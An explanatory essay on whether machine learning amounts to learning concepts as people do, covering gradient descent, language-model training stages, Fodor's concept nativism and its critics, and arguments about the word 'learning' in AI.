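# Do AI systems learn concepts as people do, and does an intelligence explosion depend on it?

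## What happens inside a machine when it is said to learn?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program's outputs score well on some measure, so engineers don't have to write the rules by hand. It produced the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two claims about such systems are in dispute. The first is that they learn as people do, and in particular that they acquire concepts, which are internal representations of a kind, a property or a relation that a thinker can use in many different thoughts and tasks. The second is that AI could undergo an intelligence explosion. On this hypothesis, AI systems would help build better AI systems, which would then help build better ones still. This process, called recursive self-improvement, would make AI capability grow at an accelerating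 rate to far above the human level.

People often link the question of whether machines learn as people do to the question of whether an intelligence explosion will happen. A sceptic may argue that a machine that only fits statistics will never improve itself, while someone more worried may argue that a machine that learns like a child will soon surpass its makers. Both arguments need an account of what training does. People disagree much less about that, because training is arithmetic that engineers write down and run.

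### One parameter, adjusted

Training changes a model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A very simple model has a single parameter, w, and multiplies its input by w: y = wx. Suppose w starts at 1, and the only training example has an input of 2 and a right answer, or target, of 6. The model then predicts 2, which is 4 too low. The loss measures how bad a prediction is. A common choice is the square of the error, which here is 16.

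The computer now calculates which way to move w. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, and for the squared loss it equals 2x(wx − target), which comes to 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that increasing w slightly would reduce the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a step size (also called the learning rate) and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6, the loss falls to 5.76, and the computer repeats the process from the new w.

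| Steps taken | w | Prediction | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.75 | −3.46 |

Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, so w approaches 3, where the loss is zero. With a step size of 0.25, the first step would instead move w to 5, the prediction would overshoot to 10, and the loss would be 16 again. After that, w would alternate between 1 and 5 forever.

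If we add a second example, with an input of 1 and a target of 2, no value of w fits both examples. Gradient descent on the sum of the two losses, with a suitably small step, settles at w = 2.8, which gives predictions of 5.6 and 2.8. Both predictions are wrong, but this value of w gives the lowest total loss. The arithmetic is the same whether the numbers stand for hours and kilometres or for apples and prices.

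### From numbers to text

A language model goes through the same cycle of prediction, loss, gradient and step, but with far more parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, describes a flagship model with 375 billion parameters.

Software called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or meaningless fragments, and replaces each with a number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model looks up a vector for each identifier, which is a list of numbers that are among the model's parameters. Layers of arithmetic then mix each token's vector with those of earlier tokens, an operation called attention. The vector for "bat" may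 start with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose those of the animal if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The training text already contains the token that did come next, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. A probability of 0.1 means a loss of 2.30, a probability of 0.5 a loss of 0.69, and certainty a loss of zero. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) has the objective in its usual form, as a sum that training should make as large as possible, on average, over all the texts in the collection:

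$$J(\theta) = \sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, $x_t$ for the token at position t, and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it.

Suppose a text reads "the cat sat on the mat", and after the first five words the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.1 and "sofa" 0.3. A method called backpropagation computes the gradient for every parameter in one backward sweep through the layers, and the step then makes "mat" a little more probable in that context and "sofa" a little less. This happens even though "sofa" was a sensible guess, because the loss doesn't measure how sensible a guess is. Texts in which the cat sits on a sofa have the opposite effect, and over many texts the probabilities move towards how often each word actually follows, a compromise like the 2.8 above.

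The objective does not specify how much a model must represent about cats and furniture to predict such text well. Keller and Eisenmann warn against inferring simple internals from a simple objective. Evolution's objectives, to survive and to reproduce, are simple too, and they led to animals that defend territories and form social bonds. The comparison shows that the inference is unsound, but establishing that a particular model has rich internals takes evidence from the model itself.

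Training takes a very large number of repetitions. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a fairly small experiment in which the first stage of training took 100,000 steps. The computer calculated the gradient for each step from about 2.1 million tokens, for a total of about 210 billion. This was about 9% of a single pass through the collection, so training never used the same stretch of data twice. Some of the *K2-Horizon* models trained on about 22 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times as many. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), recent commercial systems use hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter, although about 20 would make the best use of a fixed training budget. Developers accept the extra cost because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run afterwards.

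### The stages of training

Developers train a current language model in several stages, each starting from the parameters that the previous stage produced. The first stage, pretraining, starts from random parameters and trains the model to predict the next token in web pages, program code, scientific papers and other text. Engineers call this self-supervised learning, because the correct answer is already in the text and nobody has to label it. (Keller and Eisenmann use an older term, "unsupervised".) Earlier systems mostly learned one task, such as translation or telling favourable reviews from hostile ones, from examples that people had annotated, whereas pretraining needs only text, which is plentiful.

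Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which keeps the same objective but uses more carefully chosen data. In *K2-Horizon*, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens, and the amount of text the model could process at once grew from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists several coding models with such a stage, including GLM-5 and Composer 2. It gives as a reason that pretraining data contains almost no records of AI agents using tools to carry out tasks in many steps.

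A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and run gradient descent on them, using the same arithmetic as in the toy model. They usually count the loss only on the response tokens. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a set of about 100,000 worked tasks averaging 45,000 tokens each, or about 4.5 billion tokens in total. That is far fewer than in pretraining, and the step size was also small (0.00001).

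In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it produces itself. Each answer receives a score, and the training step makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may derive from people's ratings, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from a verifier, a check independent of the model such as a proof checker or a program test. Suppose the model generates eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. A common family of methods then raises the probability of the tokens in the two answers above the average and lowers that of the tokens in the six below it. If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training.

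So this kind of training depends heavily on what the model can already do some of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training, during which the Qwen models had seen a great deal of written-out reasoning. They already corrected themselves now and then, so reinforcement had something to strengthen.

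The order of the training stages can vary. The *K2-Horizon* developers tested a late version of their model, found gaps such as unfamiliarity with some formats for agent software, and closed them with one more round of supervised fine-tuning.

### Learning without a change of parameters

When people use the finished model, its parameters normally stay fixed. In the toy example, w keeps the value it reached in training and only x varies. A user who corrects a chatbot's mistake does not change its parameters. Whether systems could usefully keep learning after release is a separate research problem.

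A model's performance can still improve within a conversation. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs "lamp, pmal", "stone, enots" and "river, revir", and then the word "cloud". A capable model will probably continue with "duolc", even though nobody has stated the rule. It would be very unlikely to do so given "cloud" alone. This is in-context learning, which means improving at a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the parameters. The examples affect the vectors that the model computes for later tokens, much as "baseball" affects "bat". Those vectors last only while the text is in the model's context, so a new conversation starts without them, whereas a change to the parameters carries over into every later conversation with every user.

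van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, see a shift in their field from learning during training towards learning at the time of use. Much of the software around current models supports this by saving notes and putting them into later prompts, so that the system as a whole retains something. The model itself still has the same parameters and a longer input.

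### What the field means by the word

Both kinds of improvement fit the definition that textbooks usually quote, from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1997): a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on T, as measured by P, improves with E. For a program that learns to play checkers, T is playing the game, P might be the percentage of games won, and E is the games it plays against itself. For pretraining, T is predicting the next token, P is the loss, and E is the text.

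The toy model also meets this definition. Its task is to produce an output for an input, its experience is one pair of numbers, and its performance improved when the loss fell from 16 to 5.76. By this definition, both a single multiplication and a child getting better at long division can learn. The definition does not require concepts, understanding or awareness, nor does it require the improvement to last or to extend to any task outside T.

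Mitchell's definition is useful to engineers because they can check whether a program meets it without settling any philosophical questions first. But it cannot settle whether machines learn as people do. A falling loss shows only that a program is learning in Mitchell's technical sense. Someone who denies that machines really learn must have a more demanding sense in mind, and should explain what else learning requires.

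In 1955, Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, completed a checkers program that learned, and it appeared on television on 24 February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes the work as programming a computer to behave in a way that people would call learning if a human being or an animal did it. Samuel left the philosophical side for another place. In a later essay, quoted in *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021), he put the word "learn" in quotation marks.

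Samuel's program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it found with a weighted sum of 16 terms, drawn from a list of 38. After each of its moves, it compared its score for an earlier position with a new score based on further play and looking ahead, then shifted the weights to bring the two closer. Samuel described the process as a search for "the highest point in multidimensional scoring space". The idea is recognisably the same as gradient descent, though his rule for changing the weights was different. Over an initial series of 28 games, the program went from extremely poor play to being described as "a better-than-average player", although it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

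Samuel decided what counted as better play. He fixed by hand the sign of the term for having more pieces than the opponent, and he remarked that with the sign reversed the program would only learn to play give-away checkers better and better. He also supplied the 38 terms himself, because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to generate its own. He tried and failed to define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use, so he could not include them. A modern network is given no such list, and whatever its vectors encode develops during training. This is why the question of machine concepts is open for language models in a way that it never was for Samuel's program.

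Samuel's experiments also show how learning differs from recursive self-improvement. In the first series, the weights swung erratically. Samuel traced the causes and changed the learning procedure. Among other changes, he had the program bring in a new term every 32 moves instead of every eight, and he made it harder for a lucky win to lock in a bad set of weights. In the first 28 games of the next series, the learning version won 18, lost four and drew six against a copy whose weights stayed fixed during each game. Before the changes it had won 16 and lost 12, though Samuel warned that the figures were not strictly comparable. The program adjusted its weights, while Samuel improved how it did so. Gradient descent likewise changes the parameters but leaves the loss, the data, the step size and the network design as the engineers set them. Recursive self-improvement would require AI systems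 to do a growing share of the engineers' work.

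## What does a person do when learning a concept?

Mitchell's definition of learning covers both a child and a single multiplication, so anyone who doubts that machines really learn needs a fuller account of what the child does. Philosophers and psychologists have offered several, but they disagree about what a concept is and what it takes to have one. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose arguments shaped the debate, held that people never learn their basic concepts.

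### One lemon, three theories

On the classical theory, a concept is a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* explains a definition as a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a thing to fall under the concept. For lemons, the Encyclopedia of the Mind suggests "pale yellow, tart, oval citrus fruit". A child who learns the concept of a lemon would be learning these conditions. But an unripe lemon is green and still a lemon, and most attempts to repair such definitions run into further exceptions.

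On the prototype theory, the concept of a lemon is a summary of the features lemons tend to have, none of which is required. A green lemon has the right shape, smell and taste, so it counts, though it is a poor example. People learn the concept by picking up these tendencies from the lemons they come across. (On the related exemplar theory, people remember particular lemons and compare new fruit with them.) The prototype theory handles green lemons well but has trouble excluding plastic ones, which may look more typical than real lemons.

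Psychologists' "theory theory" explains why people don't count a plastic lemon as a lemon. On this view, the concept of a lemon belongs to a small theory of what makes lemons what they are, in which they grow on lemon trees and something inside them causes their colour and taste. Children reason like this about animals. According to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2024), they reliably judge that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat.

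The same entry reports that researchers have largely stopped choosing between prototypes, exemplars and theories. People use all three, sometimes for the same subject matter on different occasions. So when we ask whether a machine learns what a lemon is as people do, there may be no single human way to compare it with.

### What it takes to have the concept

If concepts are definitions, having a concept means knowing its definition. But people have found few good definitions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) credits Ludwig Wittgenstein with an alternative view, that having a concept means appreciating its role in thought and practice. Many later philosophers treat having a concept as a kind of know-how, such as being able to tell lemons from limes and draw sensible conclusions about them. Fodor (2004) called this view pragmatism and opposed it.

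Gareth Evans (1982) proposed the generality constraint, a condition on how thoughts combine. Someone who can think that this lemon is ripe, and who has the concept of being stolen, must be able to think that this lemon is stolen. Under this constraint, a creature that responds correctly to ripe lemons but can't think anything else about lemons doesn't have the concept of a lemon.

On Fodor's own account, to have the concept of a lemon is to have a mental symbol that lemons reliably activate. A lime in poor light may activate it too, but only because lemons do. If lemons stopped activating the symbol, limes would stop as well, but lemons would still activate it if limes stopped. Having the concept requires no knowledge, skill or particular belief about lemons. Fodor's example was the ancient Greeks, who could think about stars although they believed stars were holes in the fabric of the heavens.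 A test of facts about lemons could not settle whether someone had the concept on Fodor's account, though it might come close on the know-how view.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor illustrated his argument with a common kind of psychology experiment, which *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) describes in detail. The experimenter invents a word, "flurg", and privately decides that it means green. A volunteer sees cards with coloured shapes, says whether each one is flurg, and hears whether she was right. She might first guess that flurg means circular. A card with a green circle seems to confirm this, but then she calls a red circle flurg and the experimenter corrects her. She tries "green" next and sorts every card correctly from then on.

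Psychologists called this concept learning. But the volunteer had to be able to think of things as green to test the idea that flurg things are the green things, and to notice which cards supported it. She used a concept she already had to find out what a new word meant.

In its best-known form, from 1981, the argument goes as follows:

1. Leaving aside miracles and futuristic surgery, people either learn a concept or have it innately.
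2. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about it and test them against experience.
3. A hypothesis about a concept must either use that concept already or build it out of simpler ones that the learner has.
4. Most concepts that we express in a single word aren't built out of simpler ones.
5. So people don't learn most of these concepts, and must have them innately.

The second premise is needed because learning a concept has to differ from acquiring it through a pill or a blow to the head. Fodor thought the difference was that a learner gets evidence from experience, which gives them some reason to think the concept applies to some things and not others. The third premise does not rule out learning complex concepts. Someone who has the concepts of green and square can combine them for the first time into "green or square" and test the new concept on green things and square things.

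Premise four is that most ordinary words express concepts that aren't built from simpler ones. Fodor's favourite example was the verb "to paint". It can't just mean covering something with paint, because an exploding paint factory covers the bystanders without painting them. Nor is it enough that a person does the covering on purpose. Michelangelo deliberately covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. Requiring that covering the surface be the person's main aim doesn't work either, because that was Michelangelo's main aim when he dipped the tip of his brush in paint, and he wasn't painting his brush. Laurence and Margolis wonder whether calling some of these cases painting is merely odd, rather than false. Fodor also argued that treating concepts as prototypes doesn't explain how they could be built from simpler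 ones, because prototypes don't combine properly. A typical pet fish is something like a goldfish, which resembles neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

An adult knows at least 60,000 words, so this conclusion implies that infants would be born with at least 60,000 concepts, including the concept of a carburettor. Fodor ended the 1981 paper by admitting "I am not convinced myself." In 2008 he nevertheless went further and dropped premise four, arguing that even "green or triangular" can't be learned, because anyone who tests the hypothesis is already thinking of things as green or triangular. He also gave up the claim that unlearned concepts must be innate, since experience might teach people a stereotype and some brute process in the brain might then produce a concept to go with it.

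The same applies to neural networks. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, point out that a network's design fixes in advance every setting its weights could take, and that training only selects among them. In the model y = wx, for example, 3 was a possible value of w before training began. If Fodor was right that people don't learn basic concepts, a sceptic can't complain that machines fail to learn them as people do.

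### Learning without testing hypotheses

The philosopher Hilary Putnam answered that evolution could not have foreseen carburettors. Laurence and Margolis agree that Darwin would easily win if they had to choose between him and Fodor, but they object that this doesn't show where Fodor went wrong. They suggest asking first what it is to have a concept, and then how a mind could get into that state. They use Fodor's own theory of what having a concept is as their example, because he designed it to cover concepts that aren't built from simpler ones.

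Suppose a child sees her first zebra. She creates a new mental symbol for it and stores its shape, its stripes and the way it moves. She also tends to assume that something inside zebras makes them zebras. What she has stored will let later zebras activate the symbol. A horse might activate it too, but she will stop judging it to be a zebra if she learns that it has the wrong insides. Her symbol now has the relation to zebras that Fodor's theory requires. She hasn't tested any hypothesis about what the concept is. She also hasn't built it from simpler concepts, since her beliefs about zebras could change while the concept stayed the same.

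In this reply, Laurence and Margolis concede that the child needs an innate tendency to attend to shape and another to believe in hidden essences. They describe their account as the barest sketch, for one kind of concept, and admit that nobody knows which theory of content is correct.

Fodor objected that the child has learned a theory about zebras but merely acquired the concept. A man might be dropped on his head, wake up believing that the planets circle the earth, and so acquire the concept of a planet without learning anything. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reply that such freak cases don't show that people ordinarily acquire concepts without learning, just as penguins don't show that birds can't fly. They add that people can acquire complex concepts with no sign of hypothesis testing, as when a traveller acquires the concept of a black swan by seeing one, or a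 student acquires the concept of a valid argument by hearing a logic teacher define it. A mechanism could even monitor how often two properties occur together and automatically form a concept of the combination.

A reply to the 2008 argument describes a dancer trying to work out the steps of a Scottish country dance by watching her class. She corrects her picture of the sequence several times, until she realises that she has left out a single move. She is then sure what the full sequence must be before she puts it together in her mind. Her learning is not circular, because she has the evidence before she has the finished concept.

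When Fodor asked for a definition of learning that would cover such cases, Margolis and Laurence conceded that they had none. Fodor could hardly insist on one, since he believed that almost no concepts have definitions. Instead, they contrast learning a concept with acquiring it from a pill or a blow to the head. In learning, a mechanism whose function is to extract information from the environment reliably produces concepts that fit that environment. This standard is generous, because it doesn't require the learner to have reasons that she could recognise as reasons. Someone who accepts it for a child can't deny that a machine learns concepts merely because the machine tracks correlations.

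### A thought that arrives by luck

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, grants for the sake of argument that learning a concept means testing hypotheses, but denies that this is circular. Fodor inferred that a learner who considers a hypothesis about green things must already have been able to think about green things. But people sometimes do things they lack the ability to do. A hopeless golfer may hit a hole-in-one off a tree, and a student who draws one ball at random from a bag of 10,000 may pull out number 58, although she couldn't have done so on request.

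Many cognitive scientists think people search for theories partly at random. In the models Deigan has in mind, the learner starts with some theory, changes a randomly chosen part of it, and compares how well the two versions predict what she has seen. She keeps the new version if it does better, and occasionally even if it does worse, so that she doesn't get stuck. A child might, for example, divide objects into magnets, which attract one another, and everything else. She then notices that paper clips stick to a magnet but not to each other. One random change to her theory happens to introduce a third class of things, which magnets attract but which don't attract one another. The new theory fits what she has seen, so she keeps it, and afterwards she can think about magnetic things whenever she likes, although she first did so by luck.

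Deigan argues that the child constructs each theory on the spot from rules, much as a speaker constructs a sentence she has never heard. I can produce an English sentence at any time, but that doesn't mean I already had every possible sentence in my head. This is meant to answer the objection that the new theory must already have been somewhere in the child's mind for her to draw it, as ball 58 was in the bag.

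This reply seems enough to refute the claim that learning concepts is impossible in principle. But it still requires the child to have a rich set of rules, innate or learned earlier, including one for introducing new classes of things, and it doesn't show that people search this way. Deigan grants that such models have critics. Rule and Piantadosi note that the reply also wouldn't work for a learner whose search involved no chance.

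### How children might learn what "seven" means

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, describes in detail how children learn what number words mean, which she considers a case of acquiring a new basic concept. Many children can recite "one, two, three, four, five" well before they know what the words mean, so at first the words are placeholders with only an order. Children can also represent very small sets of objects, an ability they didn't get from counting. Over time they attach the first few number words to these small sets. Then, according to Carey, they notice an analogy between moving one word along the list and adding one object to the set. Once they extend the analogy to the rest of the list, they understand "seven" to mean exactly seven, although nothing they started with represented exactly seven. Carey calls this process bootstrapping.

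The philosopher Georges Rey replied that the children must have had the raw capacity to represent seven all along, and that bootstrapping only brought it into use. Carey (2014), answering Fodor's argument as Rey puts it, thinks this makes the dispute empty. If having a concept just means being able to develop it one day, then everyone is born with every concept they will ever use, and no opponent of innate ideas would deny that.

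Carey is right that this sense of "having" is too weak to be interesting, but Rey's objection points to a gap in her account. Rule and Piantadosi observe that it doesn't specify which analogies a child could draw, and that related computer models start from a formal language whose basic operations already define a large range of possible results. The origin of the small-set representations and of the ability to draw analogies also needs explaining. It is unclear how far the account extends beyond number, since few concepts come with a ready-made, ordered list of words.

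### Having a concept by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi, psychologists at Berkeley, concede more to Fodor than most of his critics do. They accept that learning can't increase what a mind could express in principle. They base this on Alan Turing's result that some simple machines can carry out any computation that any machine can. People can learn to operate and reason about such machines, so Rule and Piantadosi conclude that human minds can carry out the same computations. If concepts are computations, then a human mind could in principle express all of them before learning any.

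In practice, though, people have limited memory. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't express a concept that takes six. If it groups three of the symbols under one new name and the other three under another, it can express the concept with two symbols. Psychologists call this chunking, and it lets a limited mind have thoughts it could not have had before.

They also reject premise four, though they don't claim that anyone has found the missing definitions. The concept of painting might consist of simpler computations that are not themselves concepts, just as a text file consists of bits that are not themselves text files. These computations would have no names in English, which would explain why Fodor could never define the concept.

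Their most original proposal is that having a concept is a matter of degree. Let T(c) be the total information needed to specify a concept c, and R(c) the information that a learner must still get from outside in order to call it up:

$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c)$$

They illustrate the idea with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains roughly 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, the typist has to supply all of it. If the program instead has 19 unlabelled buttons that each insert one chapter, the typist only has to press them in the right order, and choosing that order from all the possible ones takes 57 bits.

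| Buttons on the program | Bits the typist must supply | Share already in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Letters only | about 587,000 | about 0% |
| One for each of 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 | 91% |
| One for each of 19 chapters | about 57 | over 99.9% |
| One for the whole book | almost none | almost 100% |

(For the sentence buttons Rule and Piantadosi print 36,316 bits and 94%, but that figure uses natural logarithms, which don't give bits.)

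On this measure, anything that makes a concept easier to call up counts as partly learning it. That includes the volunteer's growing confidence that flurg means green, which Fodor regarded as only a change of belief. His followers could fairly object that this isn't what he meant by learning a concept. The measure also ignores what a learner can do with the information. By this measure, a program with one button that produces the whole of *The Hobbit* has nearly all of the text, even though it understands none of it. Rule and Piantadosi don't claim otherwise, since they use strings of text only to build intuition, but the example shows that their measure can't capture everything people mean by having a concept.

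### How much people get from one example

The measure does help explain how people seem to learn from so little input. Laurence and Margolis cite an estimate that young people learn about ten words a day, averaged over 17 years. If they need so little input to do this, they must contribute a lot themselves.

In 1978 Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett asked three- and four-year-olds to fetch "the chromium tray" from a pair of trays, one olive green and the other a colour the children could name. The children brought the olive one. A week later, many still knew something about the word, such as that it named a colour, but they took much longer to settle on which colour. Psychologists now call the quick first step in learning a word fast mapping.

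Later experiments, which Laurence and Margolis review, looked at what children assume when they hear a new word. Nancy Soja, Carey and Elizabeth Spelke (1991) showed two-and-a-half-year-olds a T-shaped piece of brass pipe and called it "my blicket". Given a choice between a T-shape in another material and pieces of the original material, the children strongly preferred the T-shape. When the first sample was a substance rather than an object, they chose by material instead. Barbara Landau and her colleagues taught three-year-olds that a U-shaped wooden object was "a dax". The children accepted 95% of new objects with the same shape, but also 60% of those with a different shape, so the preference for shape is only a tendency.

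Children also look past appearances. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman (1991) asked four- and five-year-olds whether a dog would still be a dog without its fur, or without its blood and bones. The children more often thought that losing the insides would change what it was, and they answered between 65% and 93% of the questions correctly, depending on the type of question.

Adults, too, can learn a visual concept from one example. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum (2015) showed people a single handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 from that alphabet. People chose wrongly only 4.5% of the time, compared with 95% for random guessing. They could also draw new versions of a character and invent new characters in the same style. After training on other alphabets, a program that built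 characters out of pen strokes did slightly better at the matching task, with an error rate of 3.3%.

The adults in these studies had been reading and writing for most of their lives, and the children favoured some meanings over others before the experimenter spoke, so the results don't show people learning from nothing. Some of Fodor's defenders even take the speed of word learning as a sign that the learner already had the concepts. A language model trains on vastly more words than any child hears, but a fair comparison has to include what the child starts with as well as what she is given.

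### What "the human sense" usually includes

When people say that a machine doesn't learn as we do, they usually have one or more of these features in mind. The theories disagree about which of them are essential. Fodor's theory of content, for example, requires only the right connection with the world.

- People often get a usable concept from one or a few examples, with help from what they already know and expect.
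- They can use it well outside the situation in which they learned it, and combine it with any other concept they have.
- It usually brings some idea of why things are as they are, such as what makes a skunk a skunk.
- Something connects it to the things it is about. The child has seen zebras, or has heard of them from people who have.
- People keep revising what they believe about it, as the child with the magnets did, without having to start again.

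## Is "machine learning" learning, or only called that?

A program can improve at a task, and so learn by Mitchell's definition, without any of these features. Some critics conclude that engineers chose the wrong word. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized his fellow AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped those parts would have, and called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who labels the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he set out to show. McDermott would rather he called it G0034 and then tried to convince somebody that G0034 understands.

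We can apply this test to gradient descent by calling it G0034. G0034 moved w from 1 towards 3, and the error shrank. Described this way, it no longer seems obvious that anything has learned. It isn't obvious that nothing has, either, because the new name doesn't change the process. McDermott's advice keeps people from mistaking a label for evidence, but they still have to find out whether the process is learning.

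### Words on loan

The roboticist Rodney Brooks traces the phrase "machine learning" to Samuel's 1959 checkers paper. In *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, Kodelja (2019) points out that the paper does not define the field as one that lets computers learn "without being explicitly programmed", though people often credit it with that definition.

Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, think that words like "learning" do harm. Researchers in a new science need terms faster than they can coin them, so they borrow from neighbouring fields, often without trouble. "Alcohol" comes from an Arabic word for a fine metallic powder used as eyeliner. Alchemists came to use it for the refined essence of a substance, and chemists now use it for a class of compounds that includes the ethanol in wine.

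AI borrowed terms from psychology and neuroscience, along with their associations. In psychology, attention means giving priority to the signals that matter for what a person or animal is doing. In a language model, it is only the mixing of token vectors. Floridi and Nobre consider the likeness superficial and think "learning" and "hallucination" are similarly misleading. The field's own name was chosen partly to attract funding. John McCarthy recalled that he came up with "artificial intelligence" when he was trying to raise money for a summer study in 1956. A few years earlier, he and Claude Shannon had invited papers under the title "Automata Studies" because Shannon found "artificial intelligence" too flashy, and McCarthy was disappointed that the papers were about automata.

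Brain scientists have borrowed terms in return, and now speak of encoding, filtering and signal-to-noise ratios in the brain. This borrowing makes it seem that machines have minds and that minds are computers. Floridi and Nobre wonder how much of the current work comparing children's language with that of AI models is misguided for this reason. They offer no measurements, and such comparisons could be informative even if the borrowed vocabulary prompted them.

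They don't expect anyone to reform the language, but they hope the words will lose their associations, as "horsepower" did. To sell steam engines, James Watt measured how much work a mine horse did, and put it at lifting 33,000 pounds by one foot every minute. People still rate engines in horsepower without thinking of horses.

The "horsepower" example also supports a conclusion its proponents don't want, that a word which began as a comparison can become literally true of a machine. "Horsepower" could become an ordinary technical term because an engine lifts a load in the same sense as a horse does, and the same measurement applies to both. If "learning" changed in the same way, it would name something we can measure in both people and machines, such as improvement with experience, and machines would really learn. We would only have to drop the assumption that they learn as people do.

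Avoiding the borrowed words also has a drawback. *Evolving Minds*, a set of slides from a talk, discusses people who describe AI only as statistical pattern-matching. Some pattern-matching is much more reliable than the rest because it tracks the real structure of its subject. Anyone who wants to mark that difference will soon need the distinctions that people draw with words like "reasoning". This is a good reason to keep some of the vocabulary, though it doesn't show which words fit.

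### Having something and taking part

Some researchers in the learning sciences, which study how people learn, go further and call "machine learning" a misnomer. They draw on theories that treat learning as a social activity in which an agent pursues its own aims. In these theories, people form intentions, plan ahead, monitor their progress and change course. Gradient descent does none of this, because engineers choose the aim and judge the result.

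The answer depends largely on a distinction that Anna Sfard, a scholar of mathematics education, drew in 1998 between two metaphors for learning. In the acquisition metaphor, learning means coming to have something, such as a concept or a skill. In the participation metaphor, learning means becoming a member of a group that does things together. For example, a student learns mathematics by coming to talk and argue as mathematicians do, and by accepting correction when she breaks their rules.

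Fodor and his critics were nearly always arguing about learning as acquisition. A trained network plausibly learns in that sense, since training gives it something it didn't have before, however we describe it. It fits the idea of learning as participation less well. A chatbot takes part in conversations, but they don't change its parameters, and nobody holds it responsible for a mistake the way a teacher holds a student responsible. Software agents now work on shared projects and revise their work when people comment on it. To that extent they take part in a practice, although people are still responsible for the outcome.

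Sfard warned against relying on only one of the two metaphors for learning, acquisition and participation. If learning were only participation, it would be hard to explain how people carry what they have learned into a new group. So a critic who calls machine learning a misnomer because machines don't participate is using only half of what we mean by learning.

### Learning the factorial function

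Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel (2018) gave a much more exact argument in *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?*, a chapter of Müller's *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*. Their answer is no. They take what is to be learned to be a function f that turns each natural number into another, and say that they lose no generality by this, because mathematical models of learning treat it in the same way. An agent has "really learned" f only if it meets three conditions:

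1. It can correctly answer test questions about the formal definition of f, with correct proofs that it has found itself.
2. It can produce f(x) for every natural number x, given unlimited time and space.
3. It can prove that these values are correct.

An earlier version of the first condition required the agent to understand the definition. Bringsjord and colleagues replaced it because they found the concept of understanding too murky, and because people have always used tests to judge whether someone understands mathematics.

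Their example is a pupil who comes home and says she learned the factorial function today. The factorial of n, written n!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 4! is 24. A parent asks her whether n! is always greater than n + (n + 1). It isn't, since 3! is 6 and 3 + 4 is 7, but it is from 4 onwards. At 4 the two sides are 24 and 9, and each further step multiplies the left side by at least 5 while adding only 2 to the right. The parent then asks whether the factorial of every number greater than 1 is even. It is, because 2 is always one of the factors. A pupil who can answer like this, and prove it, has learned the function.

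The machine in the example is a neural network that receives pairs of numbers, each labeled as belonging to f or not. It counts as having machine-learned f if in the long run it gives the right value for any number, apart from a finite number of mistakes. Such a network might return 24 for 4 without having a definition of the factorial or being able to prove anything.

The argument then has two cases. In the first, people can learn some functions that no computer program can compute. One candidate is the "busy beaver" function, which gives, for each number of states, the longest row of 1s that a Turing machine with that many states can print before it stops. A machine can't learn such a function. Bringsjord has argued elsewhere that people can, but that claim is contested, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. In the second case, the function is an ordinary computable one, such as the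 factorial. Bringsjord and colleagues say the existing models of machine learning rule out even reproducing an accurate definition of it, let alone giving proofs.

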